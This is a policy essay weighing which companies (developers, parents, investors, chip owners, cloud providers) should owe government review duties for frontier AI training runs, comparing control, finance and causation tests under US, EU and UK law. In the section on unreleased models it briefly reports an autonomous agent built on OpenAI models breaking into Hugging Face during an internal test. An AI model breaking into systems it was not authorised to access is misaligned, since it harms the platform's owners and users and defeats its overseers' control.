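# Who Should Answer to Government for AI Training Compute: Control, Finance and Causation Tests

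## The companies behind a training run and what a review duty asks of them

A training run is a long computation in which a company adjusts an AI model's internal numbers until the model's outputs fit a large body of data. Training the most capable models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working together. A building full of these chips costs so much that developers often rent the machines from someone else (Heim, Fist and colleagues, *Governing Through the Cloud*, 2024).

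Governments have begun to write review duties, which are legal duties to notify, report to, or get approval from a government in connection with AI training or the computing power behind it. Any such law has to say which company owes the duty, and a single training run may involve half a dozen companies. A legislature could choose whoever directs the run, whoever has the power to direct it, whoever pays for it, or whoever knowingly makes it possible. These companies differ in what they know and what they could stop, so a duty that one can meet easily may be impossible for another.

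### Who does what

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has its flagship site at Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists the software and cloud company Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. It puts the site's computing power at about 1,019,000 times that of one Nvidia H100, a chip that analysts use as a yardstick. Crusoe, a data-centre builder, developed the site on a campus belonging to another company, Lancium, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* (2026). The Japanese group SoftBank joined as an investment partner. Microsoft holds roughly 27% of OpenAI and is putting up its own AI buildings on the adjoining land, according to WTOP News' *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026). When the US Commerce Department reworked its authorisations for data centres in January 2025, it allowed for this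 kind of division, with different parties owning the building, guarding it, owning the chips, securing the software and using the computing power (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, 2025).

The developer designs the model, picks the training data, decides when the run starts and ends, sees the test results, and can halt the run at any time. Statutes define "developer" differently, and sometimes the developer is more than one company. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) let a single developer include several legal entities in formal partnership, so that partners cannot split one model's development and each stay under a legal limit.

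A developer may have a parent company. SpaceX, for example, acquired xAI, the maker of the Grok models, in February 2026 (Fortune, 2026). A parent sets budgets and appoints managers. It can find out what it wants to know about a training run by asking, and it could stop one by withholding money or replacing the people in charge.

Investors are further removed from the training run. They decide whether to invest and on what terms, and they learn what the developer chooses or has agreed to tell them. An investor can refuse the next round of funding, but that seldom stops a run the developer has already paid for. Some investors have no votes. Amazon, for example, put $8.0 billion into Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, through notes that are now converting into non-voting shares, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

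The owner of the chips may be a large operating company such as Oracle, or it may be little more than a set of contracts. In October 2025 xAI was raising money for a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold certain assets and the debts against them. The vehicle was to buy Nvidia chips and rent them to xAI for its Colossus 2 site in Memphis, and Nvidia was among the investors, according to Bloomberg's *xAI to Raise $20 Billion After Nvidia and Others Boost Round* (2025). Verdict reports that the lease was to run for five years, with the chips as security for the debt. According to Cape Fear Advisors' reading of company filings, a similar vehicle leases Google's chips to Anthropic and carries about $35 billion of debt, of which the chip company Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. A vehicle like this decides almost nothing once the lease begins. It knows how many chips it has,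 where they are and whether the rent arrives. If the rent stopped, its lenders could presumably take the chips, which would end a training run for reasons unrelated to the model.

A data-centre operator manages the building, electricity and cooling. It can see how much power a hall draws but has no particular reason to know what the machines are computing. It can still interrupt them. Tom's Hardware reports that winter weather at Abilene disrupted liquid-cooling equipment and took several buildings offline for days, and an operator could cause a similar outage deliberately.

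The cloud provider, which rents out computing power on machines it operates, knows a good deal more. Heim and colleagues say that providers have at least billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. A provider could probably use these to work out whether a customer is training a large model and how much computing power it has consumed. Without access to the customer's code and data, the provider cannot check what data went into the model or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. It can cut the customer off if the contract allows. When a reseller buys capacity and sells it on, the provider may know only the reseller. The reseller knows the final customer but may not operate any of the machines.

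One group can have several of these roles. SpaceX is a parent, developer and cloud provider. Its stock-market prospectus, which Willison (2026) quotes, describes training Grok 5 at Colossus II while renting capacity across both Colossus sites to Anthropic, a competitor. According to SpaceWar, SpaceX also leases computing equipment from a firm that one of its directors runs, for payments of about $20.2 billion. A duty on "the cloud provider" would apply to SpaceX for Anthropic's work but might not apply for Grok, unless the law also covers machines that a company supplies to itself, as Heim and colleagues argue it should.

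### Control over a company and control over a run

Nearly every proposal in this field uses the word "control", which covers two different powers. Control over a company is the power to choose its directors, set its budget and overrule its managers, and it usually comes from voting shares. Control over a training run is the power to decide what the machines compute, including which data and design they use and when they start and stop.

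A founder-led developer that nobody else owns controls both the company and its training runs. A holding company that owns all of a developer's shares but never asks about its models has power over the company but takes no part in directing its training. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, 27%, but the two companies increasingly develop AI separately, so the stake alone is poor evidence that Microsoft directs anything OpenAI trains.

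Ownership of the hardware is an even weaker clue. OpenAI had hoped to build its own data centre in Milam County, Texas. Under a January 2026 compromise, SoftBank's side builds and owns the site while OpenAI controls the design, including how the chips connect and how many form a single training unit, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*. The article, which relies on reporting by The Information, says lenders had offered much better terms when a more creditworthy tenant such as Oracle signed the lease. If that is right, ownership can depend as much on a credit rating as on who runs the machines.

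A compute supplier may also have the right to withdraw its computing power, which is a weaker power than directing a training run and gives it no control over the developer. SpaceX, for example, cannot tell Anthropic what to train. But in May 2026 its chief executive, Elon Musk, described their arrangement as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice thereafter, and said that if computing power became very scarce "we might need it back at some point" (a slightly longer version of the remark appears in CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic*). The companies have since changed the terms. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports, from Anthropic's October filing, that neither side can now give notice before January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other. If a law says only "whoever controls the training", a judge will have to decide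 whether a right like this is enough.

### Four tests

Under the actual-control test, the duty falls on whoever in fact directs the training run. Under the potential-control test, it depends on a power to direct a company or a run, whether or not anyone uses that power. The finance test makes the duty depend on money: what a company spends or earns, or whom it funds. Under the causation test, the duty falls on whoever contributes closely enough to a training run, usually with knowledge of it. (Knowledge can be a loose requirement; in US export law it includes awareness of a high probability, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out.)

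For a training run at Abilene, an actual control test would cover OpenAI and probably no other company. A causation test would bring in Oracle, very likely Crusoe, and perhaps Nvidia as the maker of the chips. A finance test could cover OpenAI because of its own spending or Microsoft because of its investment, depending on how the legislature wrote it. Potential control is the hardest test to apply from outside because it depends on shareholder agreements and leases that few people have read.

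### From light duties to heavy ones

Which of these answers is sensible depends on what the law then requires the company to do. The duties are roughly these, from lightest to heaviest.

| Duty | What the company must do | What it needs in order to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Record-keeping | Keep contracts, invoices and usage data in case an authority lawfully asks for them | Its own files |
| Customer checks | Find out who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the service | A customer willing to answer |
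| Notification | Tell the government that a run above a set size exists or is coming | Knowledge of the run and its rough size |
| Reporting | Describe the run, its security and its test results | Technical detail from inside the run |
| Outside audit | Let an independent examiner check the records or the model | Authority to open them |
| Approval | Wait for permission before training, release or export | Power to delay or change what the government is reviewing |

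Real laws mix these. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, called for cloud providers to check foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the Commerce Department's November 2026 remote access rule, which covers foreign data centres that serve companies from China and other listed countries, combines record-keeping, customer checks, warnings to buyers and a licence.

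If a law required every company that knowingly contributes to a large run to keep records for five years, OpenAI, Oracle and Crusoe would each have to keep documents about Abilene that they mostly hold already. The overlap between their records is useful because an official could compare Oracle's usage data with OpenAI's own account. Heim and colleagues stress that oversight otherwise relies on self-reporting by AI companies, which have growing reasons to skew the results.

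If the same test triggered a duty to get approval before training, three companies would have to apply for permission for one run. Crusoe would face questions about training data and dangerous capabilities that it has no means of answering, and even Oracle could answer few of them without reading its customer's code. If the government asked for a change to the model before giving consent, only OpenAI could make it. And if OpenAI won approval while Crusoe's application was still pending, the run would have to wait for the company that knows least about it. Extra approvals do little for safety when the applicant can't supply the facts needed for the decision, though some people may welcome them for a dangerous technology. Builders would also have good reason to turn AI customers away or demand access to their secrets.

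So the wide test works well for records but badly for approval of the training itself. The government can still require a supplier to get approval for its own acts. For example, a company that ships chips abroad can decide not to ship them, and it can reasonably be asked where they are going.

The lighter duties have the opposite problem, because a narrow test that requires only the developer to keep records leaves an inspector with only one company's records to check. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) suggests allocating responsibility by each company's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, while keeping one regulated company primarily responsible. The paper, which received funding from Microsoft, is about companies that deploy AI agents, and a training run raises different risks. Its scheme still fits the Abilene example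 fairly well, because it lets several companies have different duties.

### Measuring a run: FLOP and TPP

Many review duties apply only above a certain size, which is commonly measured in one of two ways. One is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run. The other is the speed of the chips, in operations per second. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare the total to the distance a car has travelled; the chips' speed is then the reading on the speedometer.

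To get from one to the other, multiply the number of chips by the top speed of each, by the seconds they run, and by utilisation, the share of top speed they achieve in practice. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Suppose 100,000 of them run for 30 days (2,592,000 seconds) at 40% utilisation:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 2,592,000 × 0.4 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is just over 10²⁶. A US rule of January 2025, since rescinded, required a licence to export the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) of a closed model at that level, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). On Epoch AI's estimate, all the chips at Abilene would reach it in under three days at the same utilisation if they were used for nothing else.

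Total processing performance (TPP), the US export-control measure of speed, multiplies a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips. The remote access rule sets its line at 12,000,000, or about 750 H100s, a conversion that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. A cluster can therefore exceed the TPP line as soon as it is installed and never carry out a run that crosses the FLOP line.

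The choice of measure affects who can carry the duty. A chip owner or data-centre operator can work out TPP by counting chips, without knowing what the customer is doing. Total FLOP is counted per model, and often only the developer can add it up. If a developer uses 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at one cloud provider for the first stage of training and 5 × 10²⁵ at another for a later stage, the model has passed 10²⁶ without either provider seeing it happen.

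A developer's computing total depends on what it counts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends leaving out discarded branches of development and repeated computation. Casper and colleagues call that a loophole and would count all the computing the developer uses for the project, including the training of a "teacher" model whose outputs help train the final one. They would exempt free public resources and work that only reduces risks to society. They also want a separate threshold for cost. A developer that buys answers from another company's model may not know how much computing went into them, but it knows how much it paid.

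## Actual control: the duty falls on whoever directs the training

The frontier-AI laws that US states have passed so far put their duties on the developer. They seldom use the word "control" and instead apply to whoever trained the model. That is usually the company in control, because it also decides what goes into the model. But when companies train a model together, hire one another or sell one another finished models, the company that trained the model may not be the one that controls it, and the exact wording of the law then matters a good deal.

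### Why the developer should answer

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced that his company had delayed pretraining (usually the longest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks. In the announcement, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reproduces, he said the purpose was to improve the model's security and its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its makers intend. SpaceX, which rents machines to Anthropic, could also delay a run by taking its machines back when the lease allows, but that would only postpone training of the same model until Anthropic found other machines, because only Anthropic could use the delay to change the model.

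Recent bills contain many duties that only a company that directs the training can carry out. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would require a large developer to publish and follow a written plan for managing catastrophic risks. The developer would have to set risk thresholds, assess whether each model has a capability that crosses them, and use the results to decide whether to release the model or even use it in-house. It would also have to protect the weights from theft. Crusoe, which built the Abilene site, could help protect the weights by guarding the building, but it could not carry out the other duties.

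A government that reviews anyone other than the company directing the training therefore gets its information second-hand. If it asked Oracle whether an OpenAI model could help someone build a biological weapon, Oracle would have to ask OpenAI and pass on the answer, and one more company would have seen very sensitive information.

Giving the duty to a single company also makes it clear who is to blame if no report arrives. If five companies owe it, each can claim it thought another had filed.

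A developer can also tell before training whether the law applies to it, because it plans the size of a run in advance. California considers this an advantage in a definition. Its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions in SB 53, the state's frontier-AI law, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The statute's criteria, which Counsel Stack reproduces, include whether a person can find out before training that the law will apply and whether anyone other than the developer can verify that it does.

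The actual-control test does badly on that second criterion because it relies on the self-reporting that Heim and colleagues warn about. Defenders of the test can partly answer this by proposing independent checks inside developers. The July FRONTIER Act would require a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, and neither could have a financial interest in the other. Senator Adam Schiff of California, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), backed independent monitors working within AI companies. An auditor or monitor can catch a developer that distorts its test results, but is not much use against one that has never told the government it exists. To find that developer, officials need evidence from someone else, such as the company that supplied the machines.

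Even an honest developer may have fewer answers than the argument assumes. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits, told AP that it is getting harder to understand why the models do what they do (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). That hardly strengthens the case for asking Oracle or Crusoe, which know even less.

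### "Trained, or initiated the training of"

SB 53 applies to a "frontier developer", a person who has "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The law mostly requires disclosure, and developers don't need permission to train. They must publish reports about their models and, according to an analysis by the California Assembly, report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

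The word "initiated" covers a developer whose run is still going, and it may also cover a client that hires a contractor to carry out a run. The client has not trained anything itself, but it would be natural to say that it initiated the training. On that reading, the client and the contractor are both frontier developers, and each owes the full set of duties.

SB 53 also counts the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use", so it covers a developer planning a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP from the first day. The July FRONTIER Act copies "trained, or initiated the training of" but leaves out intended computing power, and it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Under a literal reading, no frontier model exists until the run passes 10²⁶ FLOP, which for this developer is halfway through. The drafters probably didn't mean that, since "initiated"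 would then add very little, but a few more words would close the gap.

New York's RAISE Act started from different wording. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered a "large developer", a person that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent enough on computing power. Because it had no term like "initiated", a client that contracted out its training could fairly argue that the law did not apply. Unlike California's law, it also provided that if a developer transferred all its intellectual property rights in a model and kept none, the recipient became the large developer from then on.

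Amendments in 2026 moved New York towards California's approach. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes the state laws as having a general class of frontier developers and a class of large ones defined partly by revenue. Illinois has since joined them with SB 315. In *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper refers to three state "frontier developer laws", which is accurate because each state regulates the company that develops the model.

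The European Union's AI Act uses the word "provider" instead. Article 3 defines a provider of a general-purpose AI model as whoever develops one, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges. This definition explicitly covers having a model developed, which "initiated" only implies. In one example from the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that has another company build a model and then places it on the EU market itself is the provider. In another, a developer that uploads its model to an online repository run by someone else remains the provider.

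So the European definition is only partly an actual-control test. A client that knows very little about how its contractor trained the model would still owe the duties, because it chose to put its name on the model and sell it. Because the definition is also tied to the market, a company that trains a very large model and keeps it entirely to itself may never become a provider, though California's definition would cover it.

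Unreleased models can do harm. In July 2026 an autonomous agent built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test that used an unreleased OpenAI model. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to third parties, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. A duty about training is better based on who trained the model, since that does not depend on what the company later does with it.

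### Companies that modify someone else's model

Many companies fine-tune a model that another company trained, meaning they train it further on their own data. Both companies have then directed some training, so a law has to specify how much training the second company must do before it owes duties of its own.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original. For an original trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would take just under ten days to reach it, so it is well beyond ordinary fine-tuning. The Commission calls the criterion indicative and accepts that few modifications meet it at present. The AI Act's recitals also limit the modifier's obligations, for instance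 to adding information about its changes to the existing documentation.

The modifier may not know how much computing power the original model took, since developers often keep the figure secret. If it can't estimate the figure either, the guidelines substitute a fixed number. For models that the Act treats as posing systemic risk, which it presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP, the modifier becomes a provider at one third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For other general-purpose models, the threshold is one third of 10²³. Somewhat oddly, if two companies modified the same model, trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, and only one knew or could estimate that figure, the other would become a provider at a tenth of the first company's threshold. This gives modifiers a reason to ask developers for the figure.

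A more serious objection is that a dangerous change can take very little computing power. Someone with a copy of a model's weights can often remove its safeguards for a tiny fraction of the original cost, and under the one-third criterion that person never becomes a provider. The best answer is probably to have the original developer assess this risk before it releases the weights. The July FRONTIER Act does this by including the release of weights, and enabling new kinds of fine-tuning, among the changes that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

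The American wording is less clear about a party that modifies an existing model. The total counted toward the FRONTIER Act's 10²⁶ threshold includes the original run and any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", and SB 53 has nearly the same sentence. Suppose a hospital group takes an open model that needed 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and fine-tunes it with another 10²¹. The total exceeds the threshold, but it is unclear whether the hospital group has "trained" a frontier model. The sentence may exist only to stop a developer from leaving its own later stages out of the count, in which case the group has not trained one, but a cautious lawyer could not rule out the other reading.

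A draft statute by Dean W. Ball removes the doubt by taking the opposite approach. It treats whoever fine-tunes or substantially modifies the weights of an existing model as the developer "of that fine-tuned model". This rule is clear and closely follows the logic of actual control, because each company answers for the part it directed. It also turns a student who fine-tunes a small model on a laptop into a developer. That does no harm if the duties begin only above a large size threshold, but the threshold then has to account for the size of the modification, not just that of the underlying model.

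### What Congress is considering

Three federal bills would go well beyond disclosure. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations for advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Main review duty | Who does the testing |
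|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as Trahan revised it | Summary released 19 November | Outside evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Introduced 3 December | Approval before release | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Discussion draft | Tests against government standards before internal or external use | Government evaluators inside the company |

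All three bills place the duty on the developer. The July text of the FRONTIER Act defines 22 terms, none of which is a cloud provider, a data-centre operator or an owner of chips. Few judges would accept that Oracle "trained" an OpenAI model because its machines did the arithmetic, since Oracle chose neither the data nor the design. Hashim and colleagues mention no duty on compute suppliers in the other two bills either. In the SAFE draft, they describe testing inside AI companies and liability for developers whose models take unintended actions against third parties.

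The SAFE draft could still affect suppliers indirectly. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that evaluates AI systems, require companies to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is an obvious input, so the government could tell Anthropic to use less of it, and SpaceX would then receive a smaller order for machines. Such a limit needs to bind only the developer, provided the developer obeys or someone can check that it does.

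The bills mostly require review before a model is released or used, rather than before training starts. MONITOR requires approval before release. SAFE requires tests before a company uses a model internally, which is earlier but still after most of the training. The July FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict development in the face of "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), but this is an emergency power rather than a routine check. Amodei's outline for legislation would require a risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model. The case for actual control is strongest for release, because a supplier has no say in whether OpenAI releases a model. It is weaker for the start of training, which requires the supplier's machines.

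One proposal in Congress does address infrastructure. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, still only a framework, would let a company own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both. This ownership limit doesn't specify what a cloud provider must report. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the framework doesn't define "AI company", so it is still unclear whether Oracle or Crusoe would need a charter.

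Any of these bills may change or fail. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, with President Trump still in the White House. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring considers the scope and timing of any new laws uncertain. Under SAFE, emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost at once, but most other measures would wait 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the draft's biggest problem.

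### Orders and pledges from the White House

The executive branch has so far relied on voluntary arrangements. A few days before 4 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models (Roll Call, 2026). A voluntary review imposes no duty, so it can leave open who would bear one. In practice the reviews may be less optional than they sound, since Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR's approval requirement would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

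In September six chief executives signed an accord with Trump that relies largely on voluntary steps such as internal and external safety audits. AP lists the signatories as the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry, but it also trains models, so its signature is weak evidence that the White House wanted to include companies because they supply chips. The White House's SI ("Super Intelligence") Force has since set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Applying the deadline to developers matches the actual-control test, so whether Nvidia has to hire an auditor would depend on the models it trains, not the chips it sells.

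### Joint training

Suppose two companies build a model together. One provides the data and the design, the other provides engineers and a cluster, and a joint committee makes the major decisions. Both companies direct the training, so under the actual-control test both should answer to government.

SB 53 may give the two companies a way out, because it refers to the computing power that "the person" has used or intends to use. If each company contributes 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the model has taken 1.2 × 10²⁶, but each can argue that its own share is below the threshold. A court might well reject this argument, since both companies benefited from the whole run. The FRONTIER Act avoids the problem by applying the threshold to the model. The federal rule is surely better on this point, as California's is on intended computing power, and a legislature could use both.

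Each partner may still leave the filing to the other. The Commission's guidelines suggest that a consortium's coordinator will usually be the provider, though depending on the facts the provider may be the consortium itself. A simpler solution is to make the partners name one company to file and hold all of them responsible if it doesn't. Treating formal partners as a single developer, as Casper and colleagues propose, would have much the same effect. None of these approaches requires the law to cover a company that only sold the partners electricity or data.

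### Training under contract

When a client hires a specialist to train a model, the contract can divide the decisions in almost any way. The client directs the training if it specifies the data, the size of the run and the safety tests, so that the contractor does little more than follow instructions. But if the client asks only for "a model that can do our engineers' work" and leaves everything else to the contractor, the contractor directs the training, and the client may barely understand the model it has bought.

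Applying a strict actual-control test would require reading each contract. That is slow, and companies would quickly learn to write contracts that named whichever of them was harder to regulate as the one in control. The EU avoids the problem by placing the duty on the client, if the client puts the model on the market. California's wording arguably covers both companies.

Defenders of the test can reply that different duties depend on control over different decisions. The contractor runs the machines, so it can report how much computing power the run has used and can halt it. The client decides whether anyone will ever use the model, so it can seek approval for release. Before signing the contract, the client can insist on terms that require the contractor to disclose anything the client doesn't know. I think this is a good reply, except that it gives up some of the simplicity that made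 the test attractive, because the government would have to contact two companies.

### Buying finished weights

A company that buys a trained model outright has not directed, initiated or carried out its training, so SB 53 and the July FRONTIER Act would not make the buyer a frontier developer unless it trains the model further. The seller keeps the legal duties after the sale because it still "has trained" the model. If the seller then deletes its copy or closes down, it can no longer protect the weights or withdraw the model. The buyer could still do so, but may have no legal duties.

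The seller should answer for how it trained the model, because it made those decisions and has the records. Duties concerning the weights, such as guarding them and reporting their theft, should pass to the buyer with the weights. New York's 2025 wording did this for a complete transfer of rights. It would not have applied if the seller kept a small right, such as a licence to use the model in research. A better clause would place these duties on whoever holds the weights and decides how they are used.

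A company that loses control of its model is still covered by a test based on control, because the statutory wording "has trained" describes the past. The FRONTIER Act lists loss of control among the critical safety incidents that a developer must report. A company has also trained a model if its own AI systems set up the training run with little human involvement.

### A subsidiary that trains for its parent

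This test is hardest to apply to corporate groups. Suppose a parent company owns a subsidiary that trains frontier models, and the parent's executives decide how large the next run will be and when it starts. The subsidiary's engineers do the work, and its name is on every contract. The subsidiary is the developer on paper, but the parent directs all or much of the training, and the word "initiated" may be broad enough to cover the parent.

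American drafters have dealt with corporate groups mainly by combining their members' finances. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a developer's size depends on its own finances and those of its "affiliates", but the duties fall only on the developer. A rich parent can therefore put its subsidiary into a stricter class without taking on any duties itself. SB 53 defines an affiliate as a person controlling, controlled by or under common control with another, "directly or indirectly". The federal definition, apparently through a drafting slip, requires control "through an intermediary" in every case. On a literal reading, a parent that holds its subsidiary's shares directly is therefore not an affiliate, and its finances don't count.

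Penalties raise a harder problem. The July bill provides for fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). But a subsidiary that rents its machines and passes its profits to its parent might have little money to lose, while the parent that set the schedule keeps its own.

Supporters of actual control would have the government look at who made the decisions about a training run. Emails, budgets and board minutes show who chose the data and who approved the start date, and if those people worked for the parent company, the parent directed the run. This test is sound for punishing a company after something has gone wrong, when investigators can demand the documents. It is much less useful for requiring notice before training begins, when officials have none of those documents and can see only who owns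 whom. A legislature could presume that a parent directs its subsidiary's training unless the parent proves otherwise, but the parent would then owe the duty because of a power it might never have used.

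## Potential control: the duty falls on whoever has the power to direct it

Defenders of the potential-control test think a parent company should owe a review duty even if it has never used its power of control. Governments already rely on the same idea when they screen foreign investments, because they must judge a buyer before it has done anything with the company.

### Why an unused power might matter

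A government may review a developer only once, but the developer goes on training models for years. Suppose officials approve a developer's safety plan in March, trusting its managers to carry it out. In June the developer's parent company replaces the chief executive with someone who skips half the tests. Under the actual-control test, the parent had no duty in March because it had not yet directed anything, and by June the review is over. If the law had covered the parent's power to appoint managers, officials could have questioned the parent in March and required it to report any change in senior management.

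The power to direct a training run is also easier to prove than the use of that power. Share registers, company charters and shareholder agreements record who can appoint directors or veto a budget. Companies write these documents before a run starts and keep them because they may need to enforce them. Outsiders can seldom read a shareholder agreement, but a government can demand a copy. An instruction to cut a safety test short may be given in a phone call that nobody wrote down, which leaves the government no record to demand.

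A hostile owner has good reason not to use its power early. An investor that wants a copy of a model's weights gains little by quarrelling with the developer over budgets for two years beforehand, and would do better to stay quiet until the model is worth taking. Careless owners are a more common problem. The actual-control test gives them an incentive to stay careless, because a parent company that asks no questions about a training run has the best evidence that it did not direct the run. There may also be no instruction to find, because managers know who can dismiss them and often do what an owner wants without being told.

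### The US definition: power "whether or not exercised"

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for national security risks. Much of its authority depends on whether the buyer gains "control". The federal regulation *§ 800.208 Control* (eCFR) defines control as the direct or indirect power, "whether or not exercised", to determine, direct or decide important matters affecting a company. This power can come from a majority or "dominant minority" of the votes (the regulation sets no percentage for the latter), board seats, proxy votes, a special share, a contract, an informal agreement to act together, or "other means".

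The definition lists ten kinds of important matter, and several could determine whether a training run goes ahead. These include closing or moving research facilities, approving the operating budget, and entering or ending significant contracts, which for an AI developer would include its contract with a cloud provider. The list also covers appointing and dismissing senior managers and setting policy on confidential technical information, such as model weights. It is open-ended, so power over a similarly important matter also counts.

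The worked examples in the regulation show that rights matter more than percentages.

| Investor's stake | Other rights | Control? |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of a partnership, as general partner | Sole authority over all important matters | Yes |
| 7% of votes | Can terminate the company's significant contracts | Yes |
| 9% of shares | Can veto important decisions, including the dismissal of senior executives | Yes |
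| 13% of shares | One of seven board seats, plus standard minority protections | No |
| 20% of shares | Binding promise to stay passive; can block certain dealings with majority investors | No |

The investor with 9% has only vetoes, so it cannot make the company do anything new. It still has control because it can block the dismissal of the people who run the business. At an AI developer, those people would decide what to train.

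The regulation lists six minority protections, most of them vetoes, that do not in themselves confer control. A minority investor may block a sale of substantially all the company's assets or a voluntary bankruptcy. The investor may also stop the company from signing contracts with its majority investors or guaranteeing their debts. It may buy more shares to keep its percentage from shrinking, protect the existing rights of its own class of shares, and block changes to the company's charter on any of these points. The Committee considers other protections case by case.

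These exclusions make sense for ordinary companies, because they let an investor protect its money without running the business. A legislature that borrowed the list for AI might want to reconsider the exclusion for vetoes over selling the company's assets. A developer's most valuable asset may be the weights of one model, and an investor that can block their sale has a say in who gets them.

Agreements between shareholders can also create control. In one pair of examples, an American owns half of a company and five unrelated foreign investors own 10% each. If the five vote as a block under an informal arrangement, they control the company. Without such an arrangement, and assuming no other relevant facts, they don't, even though the share register is the same.

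The test can also extend up a chain of owners. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 800.214 Foreign government-controlled transaction* (2014) appears beside a definition of "foreign person" that includes any entity over which foreign control is "exercised or exercisable". An investment fund could therefore count as foreign because of a power that someone else holds over it.

If an AI law used this definition but dropped its limit to foreign investors, Amazon could not rely only on its shares in Anthropic carrying no votes. Officials would have to read the contracts between the two companies to see what else Amazon can decide. The definition works well for finding hidden power, but applying it takes time and lawyers.

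### British thresholds and "material influence"

Under the UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021, a buyer must notify the government before its stake in a company in certain sensitive fields, including artificial intelligence, rises above 25% or 50%, or reaches 75%. It must also notify if it gains enough votes to pass or block any class of resolution governing the company's affairs. The buyer has no duty to report a deal below these thresholds, but the government can still investigate it under a looser test of whether it would let the buyer materially influence the company's policy.

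"Material influence" comes from British merger law, where it can arise with a shareholding well below 25%. The broadcaster Sky bought 17.9% of its rival ITV in 2006, and the Competition Commission found that this stake was enough, partly because it could let Sky block some company resolutions. Those resolutions need 75% of the votes cast, so anyone with more than 25% can block them. At a turnout of 70%, a holder of 17.9% of all the shares casts about 25.6% of the votes.

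In March 2025 the UK's competition authority concluded that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control the company. So a review duty based on material influence would probably have applied to Microsoft, while one based on control would not have.

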